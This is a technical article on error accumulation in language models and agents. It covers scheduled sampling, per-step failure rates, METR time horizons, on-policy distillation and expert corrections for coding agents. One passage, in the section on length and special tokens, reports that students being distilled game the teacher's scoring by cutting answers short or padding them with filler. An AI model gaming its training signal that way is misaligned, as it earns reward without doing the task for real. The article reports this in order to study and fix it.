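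The recorded states come from the model's own attempts, so the data are close to on-policy. How close depends on the success rate, because the filter discards failed attempts. If 90% of attempts succeed, it removes little of what the model encounters, but if only 5% succeed, it removes most of the situations in which the model goes wrong.

Filtering also reduces the problem of noise by removing attempts that a mistake ruined, so the demonstrations no longer have the fault that makes cloning from a noisy expert so inefficient. A successful attempt may still contain a lucky guess or a harmless error, which the model will learn to repeat. It may also contain a serious error that the model noticed and undid, which is a useful example of recovery. But the model still has to produce the successful attempts. If each step has a 1% chance of a mistake that the model cannot undo, only about one in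 23,000 attempts at a 1,000-step task would pass the filter.

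## How errors accumulate in language models

Researchers usually train language models by *teacher forcing*, in which the model predicts each token from text that somebody else wrote. When the model generates text, it has to continue its own output instead. This mismatch is a form of covariate shift that researchers call *exposure bias*.

Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, warned that the resulting errors can accumulate quickly, and proposed a remedy that resembles DAgger. Scheduled sampling starts as teacher forcing, then increasingly often replaces the previous true token in the model's input with one the model generated. *k-Neighbor Based Curriculum Sampling for Sequence Prediction* (2021) lists three schedules for phasing out the true tokens. These schedules play the same role as DAgger's mixing weight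 β. Bengio and colleagues reported significant improvements on several tasks, and used the method in their winning entry to a 2015 image-captioning contest.

Unlike DAgger, scheduled sampling has no expert to label the states the learner reaches. The target is still the next token of the original text, even when the model's own token has changed what should come next. Suppose half of the training texts are "Hong Kong" and half are "San Francisco". If the model writes "San" where the text has "Hong", training teaches it to follow "San" with "Kong". When the input is always the model's own word, that word carries no information about the target, so the model with the lowest loss ignores it and picks "Kong" or "Francisco" at random, getting half of the names wrong. If the true word is kept half of the time, the model with the lowest loss still gets a quarter of the names wrong, whereas a model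 trained with teacher forcing would learn both perfectly.

The standard objection to scheduled sampling is that a model that reproduces the training texts exactly doesn't have the lowest loss, so more data won't lead to such a model. The objection doesn't apply if the right output at each position is the same whatever the model wrote before. This was the case in the handwriting test by Ross and colleagues, where a wrong guess at one letter didn't change the next letter on the page. Image captions fall in between, because the picture determines much of what the caption should contain.

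Exposure bias may also have been less serious than most people believed. *Flipped Classroom* (2022) reports that He and colleagues reached this conclusion in 2019 after comparing text generation with and without it. But their comparison predates agents that take dozens of turns to finish a task.

### Success that decays as p^t

At a New York University debate in March 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, showed a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An *autoregressive* model produces each token from the ones before it. LeCun argued that if each step is right with probability p, then t steps are all right with probability p^t, which shrinks toward zero as t grows. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) points out that this kind of calculation assumes that errors are independent, with the same accuracy at every step, and that the model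 never corrects itself, so a single error ruins the task.

Under these assumptions, we can work out how long a task can be before the chance of success falls to some level s. Setting p^t = s and taking logarithms gives

t = ln(s)/ln(p).

| Accuracy per step (p) | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 2,231 |

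Sinha and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from LeCun's, arguing that progress on short benchmarks can appear to stall while the length of task a model can finish is still growing exponentially. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point on a test of single steps, but it lets the model finish tasks ten times as long.

Self-correction changes the result in the same way. A model that errs on 1% of steps but corrects 90% of its errors does lasting damage on only one step in 1,000. Its chance of avoiding lasting damage falls to 50% after about 693 steps instead of 69. The formula still applies if p stands for the chance that a step does no lasting damage, but then a long answer can succeed even if the model often gets single tokens wrong.

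The share of flawless attempts falls with length even without covariate shift. A model that errs on exactly 1% of steps in every state, familiar or not, has only an even chance of getting through 69 steps without an error. Covariate shift adds to the problem by making further errors more likely after the first. A curve of flawless attempts can't show this effect, because each attempt stops counting as flawless at its first error, and every step up to that point follows an error-free history. Detecting the effect requires observing what the model does after its first error.

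### Errors that make further errors likelier

Sinha and colleagues did this with a task that requires no planning and no outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common five-letter English words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and replies with the new total. The researchers tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and had them answer without writing out any reasoning.

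All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Within 15 turns, however, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one error in more than half of its attempts. A model with constant accuracy would have to get about 4.5% of its turns wrong to do so badly. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones, even when both started almost perfect.

The accuracy of individual turns also fell as the conversation went on. A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. Either the growing length of the conversation or the errors in it could have caused the decline. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, controlled what share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If the history contains no errors, only its length can explain a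 drop since the first turn. Any further drop as the share of errors rises must come from the errors, because the length stays the same.

Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even with a clean history, and it fell further as the researchers added errors to the history, an effect they call *self-conditioning*. Larger models stayed more accurate over many turns, and three with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was clean. But size did not remove self-conditioning, and even those three became less accurate as the share of errors in their history rose.

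Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because models learn to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and a transcript full of wrong totals is likely to continue with another. If so, self-conditioning differs from a car's trouble at the edge of the road. The steering network errs there because it was trained on few such images, whereas a language model may have been trained on many error-filled documents and correctly learned that errors tend to follow errors. Imitating those documents more accurately would then make the problem worse, which may be why scale doesn't help. The closest parallel is the network that keeps braking because its last action was to brake. In both cases, an expert's label for the learner's state would break the pattern, because the correct answer doesn't change when the learner's earlier outputs were wrong.

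The effect disappeared in *thinking models*, which developers train with reinforcement learning to reason at length before they answer. With thinking turned on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after one with no errors. Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step did not remove the effect. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning rewards getting the task right, so it may weaken the tendency to continue whatever pattern is in the text. Alternatively, thinking models may avoid the effect because their input leaves out their reasoning from earlier turns, so they approach each turn afresh. The experiment doesn't settle which explanation is right. Deleting older turns from the conversation also helped models that don't think, which supports the second explanation, but deletion works only because the latest total contains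 everything the task requires.

Prompting models to check their earlier totals worked less well. It helped Gemma3 models at first, but their accuracy collapsed once the checks used up the space available for text. Qwen3 thinking models barely improved and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

A running sum is much simpler than real work, so the researchers also read annotated failures of agents on three more realistic benchmarks. They judged that something like self-conditioning occurred in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). These figures are rough because they count runs in which an agent kept repeating its mistakes, which can also happen when the agent has no better idea.

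In a last test, models had to add up a whole list of words in one turn. The longest list that each model summed correctly at least 80% of the time was 2,176 steps for GPT-5, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. No model that had to answer without reasoning got past six steps. By the horizon formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to one uncorrected error in about 9,750 steps, compared with one in about 1,900 for Claude 4 Sonnet. These results are from 2025 and all of the models are now more than a year old, so the counts are not a guide to current agents.

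### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

The best data on how success falls with the length of realistic tasks come from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR rates each task by how long a skilled human needs to complete it, then fits a curve of an agent's success rate against this human time, as described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The *50% time horizon* is the task length at which the fitted success rate is 50%. It measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, not the agent's running time, which is usually several times shorter than the human time.

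Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for these curves, which is that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human task time, however far it has got. This is p^t again, with minutes in place of steps, and it makes the 50% horizon a half-life, like that of a radioactive substance. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work would have a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Only mistakes that ruin the final result count toward the failure rate, because METR scores the outcome. Ord suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that the agents of the time were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

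A constant failure rate implies that an agent's 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about a third, of its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizons were 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord considered this within the margin of error, but *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), the METR paper that introduced the measure, put 80% horizons at between a quarter and a sixth of 50% horizons. Humans departed further from the pattern. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which would imply a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but they actually succeeded more than 20% of the time.

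In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the hypothesis. The evidence came from fitting a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, to METR's data. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

0.5^((t/h)^k).

With k = 1, the Weibull curve has a constant failure rate, which is Ord's half-life model. With k below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Every language model had a k below 1, typically about 0.6, and humans had 0.37. At k = 0.6, an agent has a 35% chance of completing a task twice as long as its 50% horizon, compared with 25% under a constant rate. But it does worse than a constant rate predicts on tasks shorter than its 50% horizon. If that horizon is 12 hours, its 99% horizon is about 10 minutes under a constant rate and only 37 seconds at k = 0.6. The curve METR uses fits slightly better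 than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord concludes that nobody knows how long a task these agents can complete with 99% reliability.

A mixture of easy and hard tasks can make the average failure rate fall over time even if agents don't become steadier as they work. Suppose an agent fails at a constant 1% per minute on half of all tasks and a constant 10% per minute on the other half. The average failure rate starts at 5.5%. After 30 minutes, the agent has failed nearly all the hard tasks, so most of the remaining attempts are on easy ones, and the average rate is down to 1.5%. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and METR's data suggest that such a mixture exists. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

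In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that curves of the kinds fitted to METR's data can never rule out a failure rate that rises within every task. Running an agent several times on the same task gives more information. If the failure rate is constant within each task, succeeding four times in a row on a one-hour task is exactly as hard as succeeding once on an equally demanding four-hour task. The task length at which four runs all succeed half the time should then be a quarter of the ordinary 50% horizon, for any mix of easy and hard tasks that is the same at every length. Zhao cites a calculation by Merlet Echavarría, based on METR's runs, in which the four-run length was shorter than the ordinary horizon by a factor of only 2.3 to 2.4. This suggests that the failure rate rises within tasks, since a falling rate would make the factor larger than four.

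Zhao's own analysis found no sign of a falling rate either. For several of the strongest models, it favored a rising rate, but in the newer of METR's two datasets this result disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed with human workers.

Even a clear result would depend on the further assumption that the first hour of an eight-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested a version of this with chains of small calculations, where each step multiplies the previous result by one listed number and adds another. Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned on, attempted the same chains at 24 and 48 steps. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the task continued. In a repeat with different sampling settings, it failed on steps 19 to 24 in 1.8% of the short runs and 13.4% of the long runs, counting only runs that were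 correct through step 18. Self-conditioning can't explain this difference, because these runs had no earlier errors. Most of it came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which added only 144 tokens. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed an even larger gap between chains of 48 and 96 steps, about half of it due to the lists.

A long task can be harder from the start, before the agent has made any mistake. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct value at step 24 and presented the remaining steps as a new task, its failure rate fell to that of a short task.

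The time a task takes a human is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 METR tasks and found that difficulty for AI barely increases between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rises steadily with each doubling in length. Extending a horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This means the failure rate per human minute can't be constant across both ranges.

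Horizons have grown so long that METR has had trouble measuring them. In January 2026, METR (2026) doubled the number of tasks in its suite that take eight hours or more, but only to 31. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR later labeled any figure above 16 hours on that suite unreliable. It published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20, 2026. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), METR's new suite includes much longer tasks, GPT-6 Astra can complete work that takes a person about a week, and the feasible task length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

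If that week is a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the average failure rate is about 0.03% per minute of human time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 it was 1.2%, 40 times as high. Such a drop is consistent with LeCun's formula, which sets no lower limit on the error rate. But METR scores only the final result, so a falling failure rate could mean that agents make fewer mistakes or that they undo more of them.

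## On-policy distillation: a teacher scores the student's own text

In on-policy distillation, a teacher model judges every token of an answer that the student has written, so the student trains in the states it reaches itself. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 guide from an AI company, uses four steps:

1. The student answers a prompt, and the program records the probability that the student gave to each token it chose.
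2. The teacher reads the same answer and calculates the probability it would have given to each of those tokens.
3. The program subtracts the student's log probability from the teacher's. The difference, log(teacher's probability / student's probability), is the token's score.
4. The student trains by reinforcement learning with this score as the reward for each token. A positive score makes the token more probable in that state, and a negative score makes it less probable.

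Each token's reward ignores the effect on later tokens, so the student can train on unfinished answers. With its sign reversed, the average score is the reverse KL:

KL(student ‖ teacher) = average, over tokens the student samples, of log p_student(token) − log p_teacher(token).

Suppose the student has just made an arithmetic mistake, and the next token is either "So" or "Wait".

| Next token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Score |
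|---|---|---|---|
| "So" | 0.8 | 0.4 | ln(0.4/0.8) = −0.69 |
| "Wait" | 0.2 | 0.6 | ln(0.6/0.2) = +1.10 |

The student writes "So" four times out of five, and each time the score of −0.69 makes it less likely to carry on regardless. The reverse KL is 0.8 × 0.69 − 0.2 × 1.10, or about 0.33, and it falls to zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. *Forward KL* averages over the teacher's choices instead, which gives 0.6 × 1.10 − 0.4 × 0.69, or about 0.38. Ordinary fine-tuning on a teacher's text minimizes forward KL in the states the teacher reached.

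Both measures are zero when the student matches the teacher exactly, so the choice between them matters most when it can't. Suppose again that a drone has to pass a tree, and that the teacher goes left 49.5% of the time, goes right 49.5% of the time, and hits the tree 1% of the time. The student can learn only two policies. The first goes left 98% of the time, goes right 1% of the time, and hits the tree 1% of the time. The second does all three equally often. The reverse KL is 0.63 for the first policy and 0.91 for the second, so training on reverse KL picks the drone that nearly always goes left. The forward KL is 1.59 for the first and 0.36 for the second, so training on forward KL picks the drone that hits the tree a third of the time. The drawback of reverse KL is that the student loses variety, since the first drone goes right only 1% of the time.

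### How it differs from DAgger

Thinking Machines Lab names DAgger as an inspiration for on-policy distillation. In both methods, the training states come from the learner, and the teacher gives feedback at every step. But a DAgger expert supplies the action it would take, whereas the teacher in on-policy distillation usually only scores the action the student took.

A low score from the teacher doesn't show the student what to write instead. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, explain that penalizing one token raises the student's raw scores (logits) for the others in proportion to how probable the student already finds them. Suppose the student writes "So" 90% of the time, "Thus" 9.99% and "Wait" 0.01%, while the teacher would almost always write "Wait". Penalizing "So" mostly makes "Thus" more likely. The teacher can't reward "Wait"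 until the student writes it, which happens about once in 10,000 visits to that state.

*Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) shows, in an example with three possible answers, that the difference can even make a student worse. The last two columns below show the results of the paper's update formulas with a step size of 0.1.

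| Answer | Reward | Student | Teacher | Student after a reverse-KL step | Student after a step toward the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 5% | 30% | 6.3% | 7.5% |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 45% | 5% | 38.6% | 41.0% |
| Bad | 0 | 50% | 65% | 55.2% | 51.5% |
| Average reward | | 0.275 | 0.325 | 0.256 | 0.280 |

The teacher's answers are better than the student's on average, but the teacher rarely gives mediocre ones, so the reverse-KL step penalizes those most. Most of the probability that mediocre answers lose goes to bad answers, which the student already gives often, so the student gets worse at first. With enough training, this student would still end up matching the teacher, but the initial drop in quality matters when training stops early or the teacher keeps changing.

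Agrawal and colleagues propose DistIL, in which the teacher supplies its own choices in the student's states, either as a full set of probabilities or as sampled tokens. The student minimizes the cross-entropy with those choices, which amounts to minimizing forward KL on those states. If the states are held fixed and the student can represent the change, a small step moves it directly toward the teacher and improves it whenever the teacher is better. The teacher can also be a person or a model that doesn't reveal its probabilities.

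On science questions, DistIL raised the average score of the language model Qwen3-8B from 47.5% to 76.1% in five hours of training. SDPO, a reverse-KL method, reached 73.0%. But DistIL also differs from SDPO by penalizing early tokens for the disagreement that follows them. Without this penalty, the student did clearly worse on materials science, the subject used for this test. The comparison with SDPO therefore can't show how much of the gain comes from having the teacher supply the action.

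Researchers disagree about whether counting later scores helps. Thinking Machines Lab found no benefit from it. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* that adding up all later scores makes the training updates much noisier. Their worst-case bound on the variance grows with T⁴, compared with T² when each token's update uses only that token's score. DistIL averages the later disagreement over the remaining tokens instead of adding it up, which may be why it stays stable.

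### What it costs

Two methods from 2023, GKD and MiniLLM, brought the idea to modern language models. According to Song and Zheng, GKD lets the developer choose what share of the training text the student writes and how to measure the student's disagreement with the teacher. MiniLLM minimizes reverse KL over whole answers and accounts for each token's effect on later states.

The best-known results come from Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), which describes training six smaller models in two phases, first on answers written by larger models and then by on-policy distillation. A model trained with the first phase alone scored 55.0% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 difficult problems from a high-school mathematics competition. Adding reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% and took 17,920 GPU hours. Adding on-policy distillation instead raised it to 74.4% and took 1,800 GPU hours.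 These hours exclude training the teacher, which had itself gone through reinforcement learning. On-policy distillation therefore saves the most compute for a developer who already has a strong model and wants several small ones.

Thinking Machines Lab set out to replicate this. It fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on answers to 400,000 prompts, which brought the model to 60% on AIME 2024. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation, covering about 77,000 prompts, then brought it to 70%. The company extrapolated from its results that reaching 70% by fine-tuning alone would take about 2 million prompts.

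On-policy distillation used about 1.7 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, counting both student and teacher. Fine-tuning the student on 2 million prompts would take about 1.5 × 10²¹, or nine times as many. If the teacher first had to write the answers, the total would rise to 4.9 × 10²¹, or about 30 times as many. The company measured the 70% result but extrapolated the amount of computation fine-tuning would need, so both the 9-fold and 30-fold estimates depend on the trend continuing.

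Other developers have since adopted the method, including those of MiMo and GLM-5.

### Scores for text the teacher would never write

A teacher model can assign a probability to every token in any text, but that probability doesn't always measure the token's quality. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, the question is how many ice cubes are left in a hot frying pan. The student treats it as plain arithmetic and gets it wrong. The teacher gives low scores to the tokens that start the wrong line of reasoning, but not to the wrong final answer, because that answer follows from the earlier tokens.

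That pattern makes sense because the low scores fall where the mistake began. Repetition is a worse problem. Fu and colleagues show a student stuck in a loop while the teacher gives high probability to each repeated phrase, because a text that has repeated itself many times will probably do so again. Sinha and colleagues suggested this same tendency as the cause of self-conditioning, and here it affects the model that is supposed to correct the problem. Unlike the noisy expert's mistakes in the theorem by Sriraman and colleagues, this mistake doesn't average out, because a teacher that gives high probability to a loop will do so every time.

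*Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026) describes a related problem called "prefix failure". When the student has started down a wrong path, the teacher splits its probability between continuing that path and turning back, so the student gets a mixed signal when it most needs a correction.

Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly a teacher loses its advantage as the student's text gets longer. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, they collected student answers longer than 16,000 tokens, cut them off at various points and had the teacher finish them. When the teacher took over after 1,000 tokens, its accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's. After 16,000, it was 2 points higher. Answers this long are probably ones in which the student was already struggling, so the decline may be slower in typical answers. Answer length also mattered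 in training, where students did best with a maximum of 3,000 to 7,000 tokens. At 10,000 and 15,000, training became unstable late on. In the 15,000-token run, the student's choices became erratic first at the ends of its answers, then progressively earlier.

*Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that when the student's attempt is wrong, the teacher becomes markedly less able to finish the answer as the attempt gets longer. The method therefore trains the student on all of a correct answer but only the beginning of a wrong one. This avoids bad scores but discards the later states, where the student could have learned to recover. *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026) instead changes the teacher, first training it by reinforcement learning to reach correct solutions from beginnings that the student wrote.

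Even a good teacher may help little at any single token. A second paper titled *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, from October 2026, had the teacher write part of a student's answer before the student continued. Compared with letting the student try again from the same place, one token from the teacher raised the success rate by 1.4 percentage points, 16 tokens by 3.3, and 128 tokens by 16.5. Recovering in these answers evidently took a series of good choices, so a student has to learn the whole series before most of the benefit appears.

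### Weak students and unsuitable teachers

A student's early answers may be too poor for anyone's corrections to help. *Learning Dynamics of On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) describes how this problem can get worse during training. The student picks up habits that the teacher scores well, such as writing "wait" and reconsidering, without the skill to use them. Its answers become longer and less coherent, and it then trains on those answers.

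The remedy is to fine-tune the student on the teacher's answers first. Hong and colleagues found that this did little for weak students' accuracy at first, but that on-policy distillation afterwards produced substantial gains. Without enough fine-tuning, on-policy distillation could make their writing worse. Li and colleagues similarly found that a student of 1.7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 200,000 of the teacher's answers, gained more from on-policy distillation than one that wasn't fine-tuned first, and stayed ahead throughout, although it had also received more training in total. Fine-tuning makes the teacher's preferred tokens probable enough for the student to sample them, which solves the problem of the "Wait" that never appears. Warm-Stagger also uses demonstrations first and then queries.

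Li and colleagues tried two teachers on a 1.5-billion-parameter student to find out why a stronger teacher sometimes doesn't help. One was a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, trained on the same data. The other, JustRL-1.5B, was the student after further reinforcement learning, and it scored slightly below the larger model. The student didn't improve with the larger teacher, but with JustRL-1.5B it closed more than 80% of the gap between its own score and that teacher's.

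Li and colleagues then reversed the experiment, making JustRL-1.5B the student and the 7-billion-parameter model its teacher. Although the teacher scored slightly higher than the student, the student lost everything it had gained from reinforcement learning. Using the model that JustRL-1.5B was built from as the teacher had almost exactly the same effect. They conclude that the teacher needs to reason in a way compatible with the student's and to have abilities that the student's training did not provide.

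In *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether those abilities are simply the knowledge needed to solve the training problems. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on problems its teacher had failed, then separately on problems the teacher had solved. Its average score on six math tests rose by 13.7 points with the failed problems and 13.4 with the solved ones. A larger teacher without the extra reinforcement learning raised the average by about one point at most, even on problems that teacher had solved.

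Yang and colleagues argue that the student learns where to keep several lines of reasoning open. A good teacher spreads its probability over many tokens at some points and puts most of it on one token at others. When they imposed a successful teacher's pattern of uncertainty on an unsuccessful teacher, without changing which tokens it preferred, the student improved. This may also explain how a teacher that gets the answer wrong can still be useful, since its habits of reasoning don't depend on that answer.

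### Length, special tokens and the measured fixes

*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (July 2026) found that students can improve their scores by cutting their answers short or padding them. For example, if most scores are negative and training adds them up, a shorter answer gets a smaller total penalty. If training averages the scores instead, predictable filler dilutes the bad ones. The paper proposes capping extreme scores or compressing them on a logarithmic scale. With these changes, the method outperformed reinforcement learning and other versions of on-policy distillation across seven benchmarks.

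Another problem arises when the two models divide text into tokens differently. Fu and colleagues give the example of a tag that marks the start of the model's reasoning. The student writes it as three tokens, but the teacher would split it in different places, so the teacher gives the student's first token a very low probability even though the finished tag is identical. *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (2026) tested when such a mismatch does harm. When the researchers penalized an ordinary token every time the student used it, the student switched to alternatives that the teacher also accepted. In one case, the token's share of the text fell from 1.8% to 0.02%. The penalty does harm when an answer needs the token, as with the end-of-answer marker.

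Fu and colleagues tested two fixes with a student and teacher of 7 billion parameters each. The first ignores the scores on problematic special tokens. The second compares the two models' probabilities for the teacher's most probable next tokens, instead of scoring only the token the student chose. They combined the second fix with a sampling rule that stops the student from choosing very improbable tokens.

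| Training | Average on five math tests |
|---|---|
| None | 28.2% |
| One-token scores | 36.4% |
| One-token scores, special tokens ignored | 40.7% |
| Comparison over the teacher's top tokens | 41.7% |
| The same, special tokens ignored | 41.5% |

Ignoring special tokens raised the average score by 4.3 points. AIME 2024 accounts for 3.3 of those points, because its score rose from 10.0% to 26.7%, or five more problems out of 30. When training alternated between math and household tasks, the comparison over top tokens raised the math average from 34.8% to 41.7%, which is the paper's headline relative gain of 19.8%. This method depended heavily on the sampling rule. On AIME 2024, averaged over 32 attempts per problem, the comparison scored 17.7% without the rule and 23.6% with it, while one-token scoring with the rule reached 21.6%.

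Li and colleagues, by contrast, found that one-token scores were sufficient and that comparing more tokens added little. The two results are closer than they seem, partly because Li's teacher was a further-trained copy of the student, which rules out most mismatches. Also, the advantage of comparing more tokens in the table shrinks to about one point once one-token scoring ignores special tokens. Fu and colleagues also cite DeepSeek-V4 among reports that comparing the whole vocabulary can work better.

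### Gains without a teacher

Some of the improvement may not come from the teacher. In *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?*, Ding and Zhang (2026) examined the teacher's scores on the tokens of the final answer, where a program can check whether the answer is correct. They counted a score as wrong if it was negative on a correct answer or positive on an incorrect one. The scores were wrong 30.6% of the time with a 4-billion-parameter teacher and 50.6% of the time with a 235-billion-parameter teacher. The larger teacher gave negative scores to nearly everything, including 97.8% of correct answers. Yet students that trained only on answers with wrong scores improved about as much as the other students.

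A positive score on a wrong answer is weak evidence against the teacher because, as with the ice cubes, the mistake usually lies earlier. Ding and Zhang's second experiment is stronger evidence. They removed the teacher and gave a fixed score of −0.5 to the 20% of tokens to which the student had assigned the lowest probability when it wrote them. The student, Qwen3-1.7B, improved about as much on AIME 2024 as it did with a teacher. When they made the penalty larger wherever the student was more uncertain, the student scored 50.0%, compared with 35.1% for ordinary on-policy distillation. This training makes the student avoid its own unlikely choices, which are often slips.

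This can't be the whole explanation. If every teacher worked by penalizing unlikely tokens, the choice of teacher would hardly matter, and a teacher could not have lowered JustRL-1.5B back to its earlier level. The student in Ding and Zhang's test, Qwen3-1.7B, may also have been unusually easy to improve. It already had a mode for reasoning at length, which they had switched off, and its answers grew to about 12,000 tokens during training with the fixed penalty, so the penalty may have revived that ability. The July paper likewise concludes that on-policy distillation helps a student find correct reasoning but doesn't raise the limit of what it can do.

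### The same model as teacher

A developer without a stronger model can make a teacher from the student by giving it extra information. In *self-distillation*, the student writes an answer from the prompt alone. The same model then recalculates the probability of every token in that answer with the extra information added to its input. If a program fails a test, for example, the model may give a lower probability to the line that caused the failure when the error message is in its input. The student is then trained to match the teacher's probabilities from the prompt alone. Song and Zheng describe three methods that differ mainly in what they add. OPSD gives the teacher a worked solution, SDFT a demonstration, and SDPO feedback such as an error log.

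The method is most attractive for problems that the student never solves. Ordinary reinforcement learning compares a model's successful attempts with its failures, so if every attempt fails, the model learns nothing. Agrawal and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 738 very hard math problems with worked solutions. Its score on AIME 2025 stayed at 50.3% with reinforcement learning and fell to 43.1% when it learned by copying the solutions. It scored 49.6% with SDPO, 51.5% with OPSD and 55.3% with DistIL. Every method except reinforcement learning used the solutions, so the differences among those methods came from whether the model trained on the solution's text or its own, and from the loss.

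The extra information can also mislead the student. A teacher that can see the solution doesn't need to hesitate or check its work, and Agrawal and colleagues cite research showing that self-distillation can harm reasoning by suppressing expressions of doubt. The teacher's behavior depends on something the student will never observe, just as the driver's braking depends on a siren that the car can't detect.

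Worked solutions don't always help a student on problems it fails, either. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) trained an already capable student only on such problems, without a copying stage beforehand. The student's disagreement with its teacher fell during training, but so did its accuracy on new problems. Training directly on reference solutions didn't fix this, and a further round of on-policy training only returned accuracy to its starting level.

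## Expert corrections for agents that work over many turns

When an agent that uses tools makes a mistake, both its environment and the record of earlier turns that it reads differ from what an expert would have produced. Suppose a user asks a software agent to fix a program that shows some dates a day late. The fault is in the file that converts time zones, but the agent adjusts the day in the file that formats dates. Some dates are now right, but others are now wrong, and tests that used to pass now fail. An expert would have edited the time-zone file and never produced this code.

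The agent's record now also contains an argument that the formatting file is to blame, and that argument would remain even if the agent restored the file. Lauffer adds in *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections* that an agent can reach unfamiliar states without making any mistake, by approaching the problem differently from the expert.

### Handing over to the expert partway

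Lauffer and colleagues measured this drift by collecting 50 runs per model on ten bug-fixing tasks. At each turn, an embedding model converted the whole record so far into a list of 4,096 numbers. The researchers then used the Fréchet distance to compare the distribution of the student's lists with that of the expert, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose steeply until turn 30 and kept growing after that. Different groups of the expert's own runs stayed close together, so the growth was not just the natural spread of long runs. The two students, which had 7 and 32 billion parameters and had already trained on the expert's demonstrations, drifted by similar amounts.

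To get training data from such states, Lauffer and colleagues let the student start each task and replaced it with the expert at a random turn between 0 and 30. The software rewrote the record in the expert's usual format, with no note that another model had taken the earlier steps. If the expert's finished code passed the tests, the run went into the training data, but the student trained only on the expert's turns. The researchers call these runs *on-policy expert corrections*.

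The student spent 29 turns failing to find out why a program that checks configuration files would not accept a list of files to skip. It read the same few source files 50 lines at a time, then started over. The expert read two more pieces of the file the student had open, noticed that the code accepted only a single string, and wrote a script to reproduce the bug before fixing it.

The researchers tested the students on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with tests to check whether the agent's code works. The table shows results for the 32-billion-parameter student, which had already trained on 2,000 demonstrations.

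| Further training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 demonstrations | 36.0% |
| 961 corrections and 961 demonstrations | 39.0% |
| 961 corrections and 2,000 demonstrations | 40.0% |
| With corrections, but also training on the student's turns | 31.8% |
| With corrections, but keeping repetitive runs | 36.4% |

A model trained with corrections solved 20 more problems than one trained on the same amount of pure demonstration. This is a useful gain, but differences in test conditions can change scores by as much. A rival model trained on about 5,000 demonstrations scored 36.4% when the researchers tested it, although its developers had reported 40.2%.

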